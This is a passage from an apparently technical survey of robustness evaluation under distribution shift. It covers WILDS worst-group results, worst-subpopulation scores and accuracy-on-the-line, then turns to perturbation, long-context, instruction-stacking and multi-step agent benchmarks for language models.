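Researchers created most of the shifts in the experiments so far by altering images or withholding a chosen part of a dataset. Natural shifts come from differences in place, time or population. For example, a model may be tested on tissue slides from another hospital, satellite images taken some years later, or census records from another state. Nobody has altered these examples, so the results apply directly to conditions a deployed model could meet.

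Testing on natural shifts matters because robustness to artificial changes often does not carry over to them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. A model's robustness to noise, blur and similar changes was at best a weak predictor of its robustness to natural shifts.

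Natural shifts between countries or hospitals have no order of severity, so an evaluator can't draw a degradation curve. There are usually few settings to test, sometimes only one unseen hospital, so both the average and the maximum are based on little evidence. Many things also change at once, possibly including the task's difficulty.

### Average and worst-group results in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets with natural shifts and makes worst-group results a standard part of the evaluation. In one dataset, the task is to detect toxic online comments, which are grouped by the demographic identity they mention and by whether they are toxic. Standard training gave 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% on the worst group. In another, the task is to predict a product review's star rating. Average accuracy was 71.9%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile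 was 53.8%. With thousands of reviewers, a percentile is a sensible substitute for the minimum, which would mostly pick out people with a few reviews that the model happened to get wrong.

The satellite dataset, FMoW, shows most clearly how average and worst-case scores differ. The model sorts images into 62 types of building or land use. It trains on images from before 2013, and the shifted test uses images from 2016 to 2018. The table gives accuracies for a standard convolutional network, averaged over three seeds.

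| Region | Before 2013 | 2016–2018 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | 36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | 5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | 10.8 |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | 6.7 |

If each region is treated as a separate shift, the average degradation is 11.9 points and the worst case is 36.8. Africa alone accounts for 62% of the total degradation. The drop over all images is only 6.7 points because the test set contains few African images.

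Koh and colleagues report a third figure, a fall in worst-region accuracy from 58.3% to 32.3%, or 26.0 points. The two accuracies are for different regions. Before 2013 the worst region was Europe or Asia, while Africa was among the best. The fall in worst-region accuracy therefore understates the fall in Africa's accuracy by more than 10 points. To find the worst-case degradation, an evaluator has to calculate the fall within each region and then take the largest.

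A shortage of training images does not fully explain the African result. Oceania also had few training images but had the highest accuracy of the five regions in the later years. Koh and colleagues suggest that Oceania's buildings look more like those in regions with plenty of data. They also found that the mix of labels in Africa differs from that elsewhere, with far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes.

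Group DRO, one of three alternatives to standard training tested on the benchmark, minimises the loss on the worst group. It raised worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the satellite images it did slightly worse than standard training, with 30.8% accuracy in the worst region.

The designers of WILDS kept only shifts that caused a large drop in performance, so the size of those drops is weak evidence of how harmful natural shifts usually are. The designers tried and rejected several other shifts, including some across product categories and over time in review data.

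### Harder data or unfamiliar data

As with the noisy digits, a model may score lower in a new place partly because the task is harder there for any model. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart regardless of the model's training data.

Koh and colleagues trained a second model to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, as the brittleness study did. They used the same number of satellite images, but took half of them from the later period. On the later test images, the second model's overall accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 53.0% for the first, and its worst-region accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 32.3%. Unfamiliarity therefore explains at least 4.4 points of the average loss and 16.3 points of the worst-region loss. The true amounts may be larger,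 because the second model had to learn both periods from the same number of images.

The same check can show that a shift is not the cause of a performance gap. In records of police stops in New York, models were much less accurate for some racial groups than for others. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not narrow the gap. Koh and colleagues concluded that the records for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and left the dataset out.

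*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop in performance into parts caused by different kinds of shift. In its example, a model that predicts employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The drop could come from covariate shift, where Maryland has more people of a kind the model already predicted poorly, or from concept shift, where people with the same characteristics have different chances of being employed there. The two kinds of shift need different fixes.

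Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss for people with characteristics $x$ in the training state, and $R_Q(x)$ the same for the new state. The method compares the two on a shared population $S$, which gives most weight to characteristics that are common in both states:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or new cases}}$$

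The terms add up to the whole rise in loss. Suppose that three quarters of people in the training state are older, and that the error rate is 20% for older people and 40% for younger people. The overall error is 25%. In the new state, only one quarter are older and the error rates are 30% and 50%, so the overall error is 45%. Cai and colleagues weight each characteristic in $S$ in proportion to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are its frequencies in the two states, which here gives equal numbers of older and younger people. On that population, the error is 30% with the training state's error rates and 40% with the new state's. The three terms are therefore 5 points (from 25% to 30%), 10 points (from 30% to 40%) and 5 points (from 40% to 45%).

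If the first term is large, reweighting the existing training data may be enough. A large second term means developers need new labels or additional features, and a large third term means they need data on groups that were rare in the training data. With many characteristics, nobody can count frequencies directly, so the method trains a classifier to tell the two states apart and gives more weight to people whose state it can't identify.

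### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Worst-group accuracy requires someone to name the groups in advance, and the group with the worst results may be a combination nobody thought of. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 on early northern and late southern images, and a loss of 4 on late northern and early southern images. If the four kinds are equally common, the average loss is 3 in each region and each period, so comparing regions or comparing periods does not reveal the problem.

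Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, propose a score that does not need named groups. The evaluator chooses a list of attributes $Z$, such as region, year and cloud cover, and a minimum share $\alpha$ of the data. The score is the largest average loss over any subpopulation that is defined by those attributes and makes up at least that share:

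$$W_\alpha=\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big],\qquad \mu(z)=\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}\mid Z=z]$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all permitted subpopulations. In the example, $W_\alpha$ is 4 for any share up to 50% and falls to 3 at 100%. The score is a tail mean of the expected loss $\mu(Z)$ rather than of the loss on each image.

If a classifier mislabels 40% of images, the worst 20% of single images are all errors, as they are for any classifier that mislabels at least 20%. Averaging over images with the same attributes removes much of the effect of chance errors on single images.

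Only the individual losses are observed, not $\mu(Z)$, so Li and colleagues split the data. They train a second model on one part to predict the first model's loss from the attributes, then take the tail mean of its predictions on the other part. They then add a correction for the difference between actual and predicted losses in the subpopulation identified using the second model. This correction serves the same purpose as the split-half check described earlier.

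An evaluator can base the share on the application. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues based it on patients aged 50 or older in the least represented racial group, who made up about 5% of the data. Even at that share, a linear model did about as well as three alternatives, which supported using the simplest one. But all the models did badly, with losses up to six times the average. An evaluator can also fix the largest acceptable loss and report the smallest share for which $W_\alpha$ stays below it. A lower share then indicates a more robust model.

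### Choosing a satellite model

Li and colleagues tested the score on the FMoW images by imagining a practitioner who had only the images from before 2013 and had to choose a model for later use. Three of the four candidates were pretrained on ImageNet: DenseNet with standard training, DenseNet with a penalty meant to favour features that work equally well in every domain (IRM), and DPN-68. The fourth combined the weights of CLIP from before and after fine-tuning on satellite images. They chose a version whose accuracy on the older images matched the others'.

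The loss in the table is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the correct label, so confident mistakes increase it the most.

| Model | Older images: accuracy / loss | Later images: accuracy / loss | Later African images: accuracy / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, combined weights | 61% / 2.78 | 56% / 2.84 | 38% / 3.08 |
| DenseNet, standard | 61% / 2.78 | 53% / 3.50 | 33% / 5.41 |
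| DenseNet, IRM | 59% / 2.44 | 51% / 2.94 | 31% / 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% / 2.75 | 53% / 3.55 | 31% / 5.61 |

DenseNet with IRM had the lowest average loss on the older images, at 2.44, while three of the other models tied for the best average accuracy. CLIP had the best worst-case score on the same images, and its lead grew as the permitted subpopulation shrank. Consistent with its worst-case score, CLIP also had the best accuracy and the lowest loss on the later images, both overall and in Africa. Its loss in Africa was 3.08, compared with 4.46 for DenseNet with IRM.

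CLIP's advantage is larger in loss than in accuracy. It mislabelled 62% of the later African images, modestly fewer than the 69% that DenseNet with IRM mislabelled. Giving all 62 categories the same probability would produce a loss of $\ln 62$, or about 4.13. All three ImageNet-pretrained models had a higher loss than that in Africa, so their probabilities were less useful there than equal probabilities would have been, while CLIP was much less confident in its mistakes.

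This is good evidence for the score, since the later images were not used to calculate it. But it is only one choice among four models, and the winner was the only one pretrained on 400 million images with text. The score also did not show where the failure would occur. Judging by the WILDS results, Africa was one of the easier regions in the older images, so an evaluator who looked only at regions would have had no reason to worry about it.

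The choice of attributes also affects the result. When Li and colleagues added the correct label to the attributes, every model's worst-case loss rose considerably, because some kinds of building are much harder to recognise than others. A change in the mix of buildings could therefore increase the loss more than one would expect from the other attributes alone.

### Shifted accuracy follows clean accuracy

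The satellite comparison was informative partly because the candidates had nearly equal clean accuracy. When clean accuracy differs, it confounds a comparison of robustness. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and plotted each one's shifted accuracy against its clean accuracy. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line:

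$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy})+b$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, about 84% into 1 and about 98% into 2. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains. An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Shift | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
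| ImageNet to a newly collected copy of its test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to a newly collected copy of its test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

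Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line rather than off it. The satellite row uses worst-region accuracy, so clean accuracy can predict both average and worst-case results.

This is compatible with the previous comparison, in which models with the same clean accuracy had between 31% and 38% accuracy in Africa. The 162 models ranged from about 10% to over 60% clean accuracy, and deviations of a few points hardly lower $R^2$ over such a range. But the models an evaluator would seriously consider differ only by such deviations.

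### Effective robustness

Because shifted accuracy rises with clean accuracy along the line, a model with higher shifted accuracy is not necessarily more robust. The drop in percentage points is not a fair measure either, since the expected drop also depends on clean accuracy. If a shift lowers accuracy by exactly 0.5 on the probit scale, the expected drop is 19.0 points for a model with 70% clean accuracy, 11.7 for one with 90% and 7.6 for one with 95%.

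Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, the distance of a model above or below the line:

$$\rho = \text{shifted accuracy} - \beta(\text{clean accuracy})$$

Here $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts, and they fit it to 78 models with no special robustness training. Two invented models, G and H, show how this differs from the drop, using the 0.5 line:

| Model | Clean | Shifted | Drop | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
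|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 70% | 55% | 15 points | 51.0% | +4.0 |
| H | 95% | 84% | 11 points | 87.4% | −3.4 |

G loses more accuracy than H, both in points and as a percentage, but G lies above the line and H lies below it. G did better under the shift than ordinary models with the same accuracy before it, so its training method may be worth studying. H is still the better model to deploy because it is 29 points more accurate under the shift.

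Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention produces in the same model, to avoid rewarding weak models. One of their tests shows why both effective and relative robustness are necessary. It scores each classifier on the worst frame near a chosen one in a short stretch of video, which makes it a worst-case test on natural images. On one video dataset, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Among the ResNet-50 models, however, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on average. The models had positive effective robustness mainly because their clean accuracy had fallen so far.

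Few methods moved models above the line on the natural shifts without this drawback. The main one was training on larger and more varied data, which added about 1 to 2 points on the new copy of the ImageNet test set. Even that was unreliable, since one network trained on 300 million images scored −0.23.

Effective robustness also depends on which models define the line. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so a classifier could be above one line and below the other.

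### When the line fails

Miller and colleagues found exceptions in which clean accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy under shift, including CIFAR-10 images with random noise and tissue slides from an unseen hospital. In the WILDS results for those slides, accuracy across repeated runs of the same network had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which means much of the variation was unrelated to clean accuracy.

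The way researchers select test images can make the relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with standard accuracy. The trend therefore bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy.

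*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that spurious correlations also bend the line relating in-distribution accuracy to shifted accuracy into a moon-shaped curve. This affects a method that estimates shifted accuracy without labels by measuring how often pairs of models agree. When accuracies follow a line, agreement usually follows the same one. With a spurious correlation, the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so an evaluator relying on agreement would overestimate shifted accuracy.

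Mislabelled training data can even reverse the slope. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models to classify coloured digits whose colour was spuriously correlated with the label, and flipped some of the training labels. Models with better clean accuracy also did better under the shift when few labels were flipped, but did worse when many were. The positive relationship returned when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. The paper also produced a reversal with satellite images, so the effect isn't confined to toy data.

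A line that holds for one representation of the data can fail for another. *Data Curation Matters*, the 2025 study that introduced the collapse ratio, used census records to predict whether working adults in the United States earned more than $50,000. The researchers trained some models on the original table and others on text embeddings. To make each embedding, they turned a person's record into a sentence and had a language model convert it into a list of 4,096 numbers. Between California and Arizona, the line held for neural networks trained on the table but not for those trained on embeddings. Three methods that adapt a model during testing did not restore the line.

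### Models that predict one class for everyone

The more serious finding of *Data Curation Matters* was that the linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift can appear to hold when it does not. In one experiment, the researchers trained 203 networks on embeddings of Californian records, each with different training settings, and tested them in California and Puerto Rico. In both places, 123 of them predicted the lower income for every person. Another two did so for all but a few people, with one exception in Puerto Rico for the first network, and two in California and eight in Puerto Rico for the second. In total, 125 of the 203 networks (62%) gave the same answer for all or nearly all people. None of the same settings had caused a collapse when the networks trained on the original table.

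Measuring accuracy does not expose a network that fails by always predicting the lower income. That prediction is correct for 62.0% of the Californian test set and 89.4% of the Puerto Rican one, so the network's accuracy rises by 27 points under the shift. Its degradation score is strongly negative, and it ranks among the most accurate models in Puerto Rico.

Collapsed networks can raise $R^2$ because they all land on the same point of the plot, and a straight line can pass through that point and the middle of the remaining cloud. In a hypothetical set of 200 models, 120 have collapsed and score 62% in California and 89% in Puerto Rico. The other 80 average 80% in California and 74% in Puerto Rico, with standard deviations of 2 and 6 points and no correlation. $R^2$ is 0.77 for all 200 models but zero for the 80 that work. The fitted line for all 200 also slopes downwards, which $R^2$ does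 not show.

The simplest check is to count how often a model predicts each class in each test set. In a second experiment, which used embeddings from another language model, 61 of 203 networks collapsed in California and 65 in Alabama, but only 37 collapsed in both. Checking California alone would have missed 28 of the Alabama collapses.

Comparing accuracy with the share of the most common class is also quick, but a match only suggests, and doesn't prove, that a model always predicts that class. *Data Curation Matters* found models whose accuracy was close to that share even though they regularly predicted both classes. A model can also have high accuracy but barely beat that share. One network was 81.9% accurate in California and 90.1% in Puerto Rico, where always answering "lower income" would have scored less than a point lower. Given embeddings from a different language model, the network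 answered "lower income" every time. Its accuracy fell only to 89.4% in Puerto Rico, but to 62.0% in California.

Scores that weight the classes equally make the failure easier to see. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, is 50% for any constant answer to a two-class question, regardless of the share of people in each class. Macro F1, the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall, is less dependable. The network just described fell from 81.1% to 56.7% on macro F1 between California and Puerto Rico, a loss that accuracy did not show. But a constant answer also gets a higher macro F1 in Puerto Rico (47%) than in California (38%), so a collapsed model still appears to improve.

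Identifying near-collapse requires a threshold. *Data Curation Matters* adds the fraction of higher earners and the fraction of lower earners that a model labels as higher earners, and counts a total below 0.1 as a near-collapse. One network in Alaska was not counted because its total was 0.14, although it gave 94% of people the same answer. Evaluators should therefore publish the prediction counts along with the threshold, and refit any line without the collapsed models.

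## Tests of language models and agents

The training data of large language models are vast and mostly secret, so an evaluator usually can't tell whether a test question is unfamiliar to a model. The studies of noisy digits and satellite images retrained their models on the shifted data to find out how much of the drop in score came from unfamiliarity, but an evaluator can't do this with a large language model. Most studies instead change a task in one stated way and compare a model's scores on the two versions. The score on the original task serves as the clean score, and the drop from it shows how sensitive the model is to the change, whether or not the new version is less similar to the training data.

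The clean score may also be too high, because questions from public benchmarks leak into training data and models get credit for answers they have memorised. Changing the questions removes the benefit of memory, and the resulting drop in score looks like fragility.

### Renamed and rewritten problems

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) made five variants of each of 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Four variants only rename the variables, using descriptive words, unrelated words, misleading words or random letters. The fifth changes the setting and the answer, but the same sequence of steps solves it. Evaluators can generate new rewrites after a model has been trained, so the model can't have memorised them.

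Across 18 models, the median loss was 2.1 points under the most damaging kind of renaming and 10.3 points under rewriting. OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6% on the rewritten problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.4% to 63.5%. Hao and colleagues conclude that stronger models do not close the gap. This is true in points, since Gemini lost 14.9 and o3 lost 12.9. But Gemini, the stronger model, lost a smaller share of its clean score (19%, compared with 25% for o3). Rewriting can make a problem harder. In one example, it changed the answer from a simple ratio to the root of a cubic equation.

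A worst-case score for wording, often called worst-prompt performance, can be defined in two ways. An evaluator can report accuracy on the whole test under the single wording that gives the lowest score, or count a question as right only if the model answers every version of it correctly. Suppose a test has 100 questions in ten wordings, and a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each version correctly. The lowest-scoring wording will get about 85%, below 90% only by chance, since all the wordings are equally hard. But the model will answer all ten versions correctly for only about 35% of the questions. That figure matters if someone can search for a wording that fails, though a typical user still gets a right answer 90% of the time.

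Similarly, when the variables in Putnam problems were renamed, the median model failed 40% of the problems it had originally solved, although overall accuracy hardly fell. Models must therefore also have solved many renamed problems that they had missed before. For example, a model that solves 30% of the originals and then fails 40% of those loses 12 percentage points, so it must gain 10 on other problems to end up only 2 points down. Much of this turnover is probably due to chance variation between runs rather than the new names.

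### Twelve ways to disturb an agent

An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, for example to read files or send messages. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon. APEX-Agents contains tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks in ordinary software applications, and scores each one as a success or a failure.

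Each test changes the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. The change removes information the agent needs, adds irrelevant information, or introduces an error. The four components and three kinds of change give twelve families of perturbation. One language model writes each change, and another checks that the goal is the same, that only one component differs, and that the task can still be run and solved. If the missing information makes the task impossible, the agent can ask a simulated user for it. Each model attempted every original task and every perturbed version once, for 25 original and 300 perturbed runs per benchmark.

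The perturbed scores in the table are averages over the twelve families. The last two columns give the mean and the larger of each model's two relative losses, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original / perturbed | Toolathlon, original / perturbed | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 / 80.6 | 34.0 / 29.7 | 9.2% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 / 68.2 | 32.0 / 28.3 | 13.7% | 15.8% |
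| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 / 80.3 | 32.0 / 24.1 | 14.5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 / 39.0 | 32.0 / 23.0 | 15.3% | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 / 58.4 | 24.0 / 16.4 | 22.9% | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 / 33.3 | 24.0 / 18.7 | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 / 54.1 | 16.0 / 8.3 | 31.8% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 / 47.0 | 28.0 / 21.4 | 35.1% | 46.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 / 52.3 | 16.0 / 7.1 | 41.5% | 55.6% |
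| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 / 36.4 | 12.0 / 7.1 | 42.0% | 43.1% |

All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues report a mean relative loss of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon, calculated from the ten-model mean scores. Averaging each model's relative loss instead gives 21.6% and 29.9%. The Toolathlon figure is higher by this method because the models with the lowest original scores tended to lose the largest share of them.

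Models with similar clean scores could lose very different amounts under distribution shift. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but Hunyuan lost 15.5% of its score and Qwen lost 43.1%.

The average and worst-case rankings differ only in the places of Hunyuan-3-High, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen has the highest average loss but only the fourth-highest worst loss, because its losses on the two benchmarks were about equal. With two settings, the worst loss can be at most twice the average, so the rankings can't differ much. A worst case over the twelve families would be more informative, but the paper reports score losses by family only as averages over five models.

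On APEX-Agents, several families of perturbations did similar damage on average, with errors in the written procedures doing slightly more. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other family. An average over families therefore describes a typical perturbation fairly well on APEX-Agents, but hides one serious weakness on Toolathlon.

Some of the individual percentages would change substantially if a single task had a different result. GLM-5.2's original Toolathlon score of 16.0 comes from four successes in 25 tasks. With three successes, its loss would have been 41% instead of 55.6%. Xu and colleagues also ran each original task only once, so they can't separate the effect of a perturbation from ordinary variation between runs.

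Kimi-K3 also started from a low score and lost little of it. Its score on APEX-Agents fell by 2.5%, but its perturbed score of 39.0 is below the 47.0 that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had left after losing almost half its score.

### Silent failures and runaway costs

Xu and colleagues read the records of all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13, its first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

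One APEX-Agents task asked how much value an acquisition would add. The correct answer is $5,871.6 million, which is the difference between the buyer's own multiple (17.1) and the price multiple paid for the target (4.5), multiplied by the target's earnings of $466 million. The perturbation deleted the buyer's multiple from a plan in the earlier conversation. That multiple still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open, and the agent could also have asked the user for it. Instead, the agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price. An agent that stopped to ask for the missing number would have degraded gracefully in Dymond's broader sense.

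An agent can also succeed but use many more tokens. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average on perturbed tasks than on the originals, but a few very long runs caused the increase, and the median hardly changed. Small changes could be the most harmful. Rewriting a tool's description reduced Hunyuan's success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one reduced it by about 5. A false description produces no error message to alert the agent. Each of these figures comes from only about 20 perturbed tasks.

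### Capability and robustness

Xu and colleagues compared the losses with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a published score of general ability, to see whether more capable models are more robust. The association was positive but weak. The rank correlation between the index and robustness, calculated from their figures, is about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. Neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, which would require a correlation of about 0.65 with ten models.

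The three models with the highest index scores, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, lost less than half as much on average as the other seven. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, and they lost 4.4% and 46.6% respectively on APEX-Agents. The index score is the best published result for each model family, which may come from a different configuration than the one tested.

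Robustness on Toolathlon barely predicted robustness on APEX-Agents, with a rank correlation of about 0.05 between the models' losses on the two benchmarks. Claude Opus 5, for example, had the smallest loss on Toolathlon but the sixth smallest on APEX-Agents. Anyone choosing an agent would therefore need to test it on perturbed versions of the intended work, because neither general ability nor robustness on other tasks is a reliable substitute for that test.

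### Inputs of up to a million tokens

Input length has a natural order, unlike perturbations of an agent's task. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs that doubled in length from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. They measured seven abilities across these lengths, including finding passages, combining scattered facts, understanding code and learning from examples.

For each ability, they calculate the area under the curve of score against length, once up to 128,000 tokens and once up to 1 million. The longest inputs count most. In the 1-million-token version, the interval above 512,000 accounts for half of the total. They combine the results into an overall score using a harmonic mean, which pulls the score towards a model's weakest category.

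| Model | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to 1 million | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 25.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% |

Extending the range changed which model came first, and GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth place to eighth. Later versions in the table lost much less than earlier ones from the same company. GPT-5.5 lost less than half as much as GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost about a third as much as Claude Opus 4.5.

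The overall score understates the decline because one of its three components uses fixed-length tests and is therefore the same in both columns. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two components that vary with length fell by 33% and 35%, while the overall score fell by 25.8%.

For most models, each doubling of length up to 128,000 tokens lowered the score by roughly the same number of points. Beyond that, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and some others kept declining gradually, losing only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and 1 million tokens. Others fell abruptly. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 66.4 to 54.4 and GLM-4.7 dropped from 30.1 to 7.0.

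These cliffs have more than one cause. When an input exceeded a model's context window, the longest input it can accept, the test software cut out the middle, which may have contained the information needed for the answer. Huang and colleagues warn that scores beyond 128,000 tokens therefore reflect both weak use of long inputs and the removal of text that did not fit.

Averages over abilities can also hide a collapse in one of them. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 31.1% on reasoning and 78.7% on question answering. Question answering and retrieval declined most across the models, but both are scored all-or-nothing, while two of the other abilities are scored with partial credit. Part of the difference may therefore be a sharp drop created by the metric.

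### One to twenty instructions

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) used the number of instructions in a prompt as the scale. The researchers randomly combined between one and twenty instructions from a set of 22 that a program can check, such as "use the word *therefore*", "write at most 50 words" or "output valid JSON" (a structured data format). They then measured the share that each model followed while giving advice. The last column gives the result for a separate test on programming tasks.

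| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 | 20, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% | 44% |

GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead at five instructions and far behind at sixteen. To test whether such declines are steady or abrupt, Anand and Chattaraj fitted a straight line, an exponential decay and an S-shaped curve to each model's results. They selected the best curve using a criterion that favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Because a four-parameter curve can fit seven points too easily, they also resampled the responses and repeated the selection 400 times. The S-shaped curve was chosen 93% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and every time for GPT-5-mini, but less than 2% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose decline began immediately. On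 programming tasks, the declines were closer to straight lines. The resampling shows that noise in the responses did not determine the selection, but the analysis compared only these three shapes.

Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 are logically impossible to satisfy together, such as a limit of 50 words and a minimum of 150. If these pairs were the only obstacle, a model could still satisfy at least 16 of any 20 instructions by choosing which to ignore. These conflicts therefore explain a fall to 80% or 90%, but not to 60% or 20%.

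Part of the gap between models may come from which instructions they drop when instructions conflict. Valid JSON is incompatible with nine other instructions, so a model that outputs valid JSON can fail many others. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the instructions as an organised checklist with notes on which to prioritise. This raised GPT-5-mini's follow rate by an average of 11 points on prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, so GPT-5-mini was able to follow some of the instructions it had missed.

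Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash look more alike on the worst-case score than on the average. As the number of instructions rose from one to twenty, Claude lost an average of 41 points across the advice, programming and mathematics tests, and Gemini lost 50. Their largest losses on any one test were almost the same, at 52 and 53 points, because Claude lost much more on programming than on the other two tests.

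### Harder tasks and unfamiliar ones

The task itself gets harder along these scales, so distribution shift is not the only cause of a decline. A million-token input contains more passages that resemble the right one, so it would be harder to search even for a model trained only on inputs of that length.

Tasks with more steps also fail more often because the success probabilities of the steps multiply, as they do for the tokens in a long answer. If each step succeeds independently with probability $r$, the chance of completing all $H$ steps is $r^H$. With $r = 0.98$, the agent succeeds on 96% of two-step tasks, 72% of 16-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks, even though the individual steps are no harder. Multiplication does not explain the instruction results, which measure the share of instructions followed. That share would have stayed at 96% if each instruction were as easy to follow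 alongside many others as on its own.

An evaluator can use the formula to check whether a decline is faster than multiplication alone would produce. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models as agents that had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting one at a time. The table shows three of them, and the last column gives the 16-step success rate predicted by squaring the eight-step rate.

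| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Predicted for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |

All three models did worse than predicted, so their reliability per step must have fallen as the task went on. One possible reason is that they were unfamiliar with long histories of their own actions. Another is formatting, since 21% of all runs in the study included output that the test program couldn't read. The success rates seem to come from about 15 trials each, so they are imprecise. The models are also several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current agents, but the same check works for any model.

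In separate tests, Mittal kept the number of steps the same and shortened the history the models could see. Performance then declined faster as the number of steps increased, which suggests that input length was not the main cause of the decline. However, shortening the history may have removed information the models needed.

### Collapse as examples are added

Labelled examples in a prompt should make a task easier, so task difficulty alone should not explain why a model does worse with them. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, tested how adding such examples affects models that accept images and text. The models sorted images into four categories, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Before each image, the prompt included correctly labelled examples, and their number was increased over the course of the test.

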